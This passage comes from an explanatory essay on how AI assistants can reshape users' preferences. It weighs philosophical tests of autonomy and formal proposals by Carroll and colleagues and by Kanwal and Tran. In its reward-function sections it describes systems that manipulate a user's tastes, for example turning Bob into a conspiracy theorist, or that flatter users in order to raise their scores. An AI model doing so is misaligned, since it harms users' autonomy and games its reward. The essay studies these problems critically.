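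Hayek also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what people want. He thought no producer could, because each competes with all the others and people learn more from each other's example than from any seller. These protections may be weaker with an assistant. Helen talks to the same one every night, and if her friends use it too, their example is no longer independent of it. She still has colleagues and a family to learn from, though. Most experiments with assistants have covered a single conversation, so nobody knows how far an assistant could change someone's tastes over a year.

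### Wants that a person accepts

Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, agreed with Hayek that a want can come from outside and still be a person's own. To tell which wants are a person's own, he used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A kleptomaniac who wants to steal may also want to be rid of that urge, in which case the urge isn't truly their own. Arrington imagined seeing a hair dye commercial and suddenly wanting to look young again. If he was content to have that desire, it was his, even though the commercial had caused it.

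Arrington thought people accept most of the desires they get from advertising. His main evidence was that they often buy the same product repeatedly without regret.

*Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (Crisp, 1987) starts from the same idea and reaches the opposite conclusion. Many people have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated by others without their knowledge and for no good reason. A want produced that way conflicts with this desire, however much they enjoy satisfying the want. Repeat purchases don't support Arrington's case, because fully successful manipulation would produce them too. Crisp discusses a cinema in New Jersey that reportedly flashed ice cream advertisements too briefly for anyone to notice. If the customers found out, they might still crave ice cream, but they would no longer accept the craving as their own.

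The two philosophers also disagree about how teaching differs from brainwashing. For Arrington, a brainwasher tries to arrange everything needed to produce a belief, while a teacher leaves part of the result to the student's own interests. By that standard, Helen's assistant was more like a teacher, because it only built on her existing desire for recognition. But most successful influence builds on something the person already wants. Crisp imagines an evil genius who uses electrodes to link a man's existing desire for power to dancing a jig. Few people would say that the man freely chose to dance, even though the desire for power was his own.

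Crisp answers that a student can still hold her beliefs after learning where they came from, whereas someone who has been brainwashed could not. This answer is more useful to Helen because it gives her something to find out and a chance to object.

Crisp's argument has two weak points. Some people say they don't mind being manipulated, and Crisp suggests that this may itself be evidence of profound manipulation. If so, nothing they said could count against his argument. The phrase "for no good reason" is also vague. Crisp accepts that actors use techniques the audience doesn't notice, because they are part of the entertainment. Helen might similarly accept that the assistant asked about work because she had mostly requested help with work. She would probably be less forgiving if the developer had found that users talk longer about their jobs and had trained the assistant to keep them talking.

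Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Advertising* describes theories in which a desire's history matters, including whether the person resisted the desire as it formed. Helen didn't resist, but each suggestion was so small that she had little reason to. It matters more whether she would have resisted if she had seen where the suggestions were leading.

### When should a developer ask?

If the developer had asked Helen at the start of the year whether she wanted to become someone who works most evenings and rarely sees her friends, she would have been horrified. Tom would have been just as unhappy to hear that he would turn down a partnership. Requiring their approval beforehand would therefore have prevented both changes.

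Requiring people's approval beforehand would also prevent a good deal of education. A 14-year-old who finds poetry dull is unlikely to agree to become someone who reads it on Saturdays. Some things are hard to value before you know them well, and a rule based on people's earlier tastes will tend to keep them from discovering those things. The rule also assumes that the earlier tastes deserve protection. If an advertiser had talked Tom into his ambition the year before, requiring his approval to change it would protect the advertiser's influence.

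If the developer asks at the end of the year instead, Helen and Tom will both say they are glad they changed. But the assistant may have produced their approval along with their new tastes. Suppose one version of the assistant leaves users torn between work and friends, and 60 in 100 say afterwards that they approve. A more forceful version changes people so completely that 95 in 100 approve. A developer who judged the versions by this later approval would choose the more forceful one.

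Disapproval is better evidence than approval, because if Helen wishes she had never changed, she reached that view despite a year of influence in the other direction. She might still be wrong about the cause, since people also regret changes that had little to do with an assistant.

The developer could also ask Helen whether she endorses the change after showing her how it came about. Suppose the records show that the assistant asked her 1,900 questions about work and 140 about her friends, that it suggested postponing 41 dinners but only two deadlines, and that the developer had rewarded it for long conversations. Helen might be angry and start calling her friends, or she might not mind. Asking her after this disclosure is closer to Crisp's test. It also resembles what Salvi and colleagues did when they told participants which books were sponsored, though Helen has much more at stake than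 the choice of a book.

Full knowledge reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because Helen judges the records by her new tastes. If she now thinks a career is worth almost any sacrifice, she may think it was worth some manipulation too. The developer could check for this by showing her Tom's records as well. If she accepts the method when it leads someone towards a career but objects when it leads someone away from one, she is judging the result rather than the method. The developer could also ask people who have never used the assistant what they think of the method, or ask Helen again after three months without the assistant. But even a long break wouldn't restore her old circumstances, because by then she may have a demanding new job and some of her friends may have stopped inviting her.

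People can also object to how they were influenced and still keep the values they gained. Someone who took up chess to impress a classmate has no reason to give it up when the classmate moves away. Helen could say that she likes her new life but that the assistant should not have steered her towards it. In that case the influence fails the endorsement test, but it doesn't follow that anyone should try to change her back.

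### Agreeing to a method in advance

Asking beforehand is less restrictive if people approve a method rather than a result. A student who enrols in a literature course agrees to lectures, reading and criticism without knowing which books she will come to love. Similarly, Helen could tell the assistant beforehand that it may argue with her about her priorities as long as it shows as much interest in her friends as in her work.

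*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes meta-preferences, which are about what one's preferences are or will become, from preference-change preferences, which are about how preferences form. Some people, for example, have racist instincts and wish they didn't, which is a meta-preference. Helen might have a meta-preference to be more ambitious and still object to becoming so through an assistant's hidden steering, which is a preference-change preference. Franklin and colleagues argue that the ends don't always justify the means. They treat learning and deliberate work on one's own character as acceptable ways to change, and subliminal techniques and induced addiction as unacceptable.

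They say meta-preferences should not always take priority. A weak wish to be more ambitious, for example, should not automatically override a strong love of one's friends. They also question the common solution of serving the preferences people would have if they were fully informed, calm and unhurried. Choosing those conditions already requires a view about which preferences count, and some people feel that their real preferences emerge when they are emotional.

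An assistant can also influence whether a person agrees to a method. After six months, Helen might tell the assistant that it no longer needs to ask about her friends. A developer could let users tighten such rules easily but require a delay, such as a month, before they can relax them. Helen might reasonably find that annoying if she had simply changed her mind.

Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process that makes a person like or dislike something. This is much broader than what economists mean by tastes. If Helen learned that her firm never promotes anyone who leaves at six, and came to dislike leaving at six, Franklin and colleagues could call that a change in preference, while an economist would say she had been informed.

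### When the score can change

Developers often train an AI system to earn the highest total score over a series of steps. The formula for the score, called a reward function, is supposed to represent what people want, and it normally stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the system can change what the person doing the scoring wants.

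In their model, the score for each step is R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the situation, a is the system's action, and s′ is the resulting situation. θ is the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they judge the step, including beliefs, emotions and tastes. The system's action can change θ, so the person may give a high score today to the same step they would have scored low last week.

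Their main example is Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob would initially score each exposure at −100, but a single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who would score each one at +100. If the system exposes him five times in a row, the total is −500 by his original scoring and +500 by his scoring as a conspiracy theorist.

| Who scores the exposures | Total for five exposures |
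|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 5 × (−100) = −500 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 4 × 100 = +300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 5 × 100 = +500 |

These totals correspond to the earlier-tastes, changing and later-tastes standards. A system that maximizes the moment-by-moment total will convert Bob whenever it has at least three chances to expose him, because the later gains then exceed the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have roughly this goal. They compare the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to scoring by Bob's final tastes, since people rate an answer after reading it. Such a rating is approval afterwards of a single reply, which may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

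Using Bob's initial judgment would protect him here, but only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one and would convert him back if he began to have doubts. Relying on initial judgments can even lead a system to change a person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would by then score every further step at −10.

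Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such a system and find that each one either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. If the system considers only the next step, it has no reason to plan a gradual change in a person's tastes, but it may still use clickbait, which works immediately. If it follows the tastes the person would have developed without it, it misses the chance to help them develop better ones. If it is forbidden to affect how their tastes develop at all, there is often nothing it is allowed to do. A developer who picks one set of tastes as the right one has to justify the choice.

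Their most careful proposal lets the system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. An assistant that helped Helen finish her drawings by six would probably pass, because she could spend the extra time on either friends or work. Encouraging her to stay late would fail, because the earlier Helen would object. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. A good literature teacher might also fail, if some version of the pupil would always resent the lessons.

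The mathematics can't show which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's example could equally describe a change that most people would welcome. Helen's and Tom's stories could likewise have identical scores with "career" and "friends" swapped. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose tastes should count.

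### Limiting how far tastes can move

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this careful proposal would too often recommend doing nothing. They treat influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and propose limiting its size. Their model also keeps beliefs separate from preferences, as economists do.

Their rule compares a person's tastes with the tastes they would have had under a baseline. The gap at time t is

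Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]).

Here θₜ stands for the person's tastes at time t, π is the way the assistant behaves, and π₀ is the baseline. E means the average over the ways things could turn out, and d is some measure of distance. The assistant must keep within two limits:

- Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, which limits the total influence over the whole period.
- Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t, which Kanwal and Tran intend as a limit on speed.

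Suppose we could measure how much Helen cares about her career on a scale from 0 to 100, and that without the assistant she would have stayed at 40 all year. The developer sets B at 100 and δ at 10. If the assistant moves her by one point a month, the gap from 40 grows from 1 to 12 over the year, and the monthly gaps add up to 78. That total is within B, but the gap exceeds δ in the eleventh month, when it reaches 11.

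Now suppose it moves her by eight points in the first month and then stops. The gap is 8 in each of the twelve months, for a total of 96, so this sudden change satisfies both limits. The rule allows it because δ limits the size of the gap, not how quickly it opens. To limit speed, the developer would have to limit how much the gap grows from one month to the next. The total is also a problem because it counts a lasting change again every month. If the same rule ran for a thirteenth month, the total would reach 104, and the assistant would break the limit even though Helen's tastes hadn't moved for a year.

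As with price sensitivity, opposite effects can cancel out in an average. The gap would be zero if the assistant were equally likely to move Helen 20 points towards her career or 20 points away from it. A developer who estimated the gap from many users would face a similar problem because some people, as Steedman notes, are more easily swayed than others. A limit that protects the average user may do little for someone who is lonely and talks to the assistant for hours.

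The result depends most on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it could sometimes be minimal intervention, but that in education it might be a human tutor. Suppose the assistant moves Helen from 40 to 52. Compared with no assistant, the difference is 12 points, which exceeds the limit of 10. Compared with an ambitious human career coach, who would have moved her to 55, the difference is only three points. A developer could therefore make the same assistant pass by choosing the coach as the baseline.

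Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline, the limits, and how to measure distance. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's tastes are already changing in a harmful direction, as in addiction. A strict limit would then stop an assistant from helping someone want alcohol less. But a developer or regulator who makes exceptions for good changes has to decide which changes are good. A limit on size was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid that decision.

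Letting Helen set the baseline would respect her wishes, but it would be a form of prior approval and could be just as conservative. If the developer sets it, it may choose one that suits its business. A regulator could set one for everybody, but might have to decide how much ambition is normal for a young architect. Even a baseline of no assistant becomes hard to establish once assistants are common. The developer could randomly give some people access and compare them with the rest, but if Helen's colleagues all work late because of their assistants, she may start to work late without having one.

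Besides this limit, Kanwal and Tran require that people endorse what happened when they look back at the end, and that the assistant doesn't make their factual beliefs less accurate. The endorsement requirement is circular if the assistant can change people by any amount, because it could then produce their approval. The limit helps because an assistant that can move Helen only a few points has less power to do this. The limit would treat Helen's and Tom's assistants alike, since a ten-point shift towards friends counts the same as a ten-point shift towards a career.
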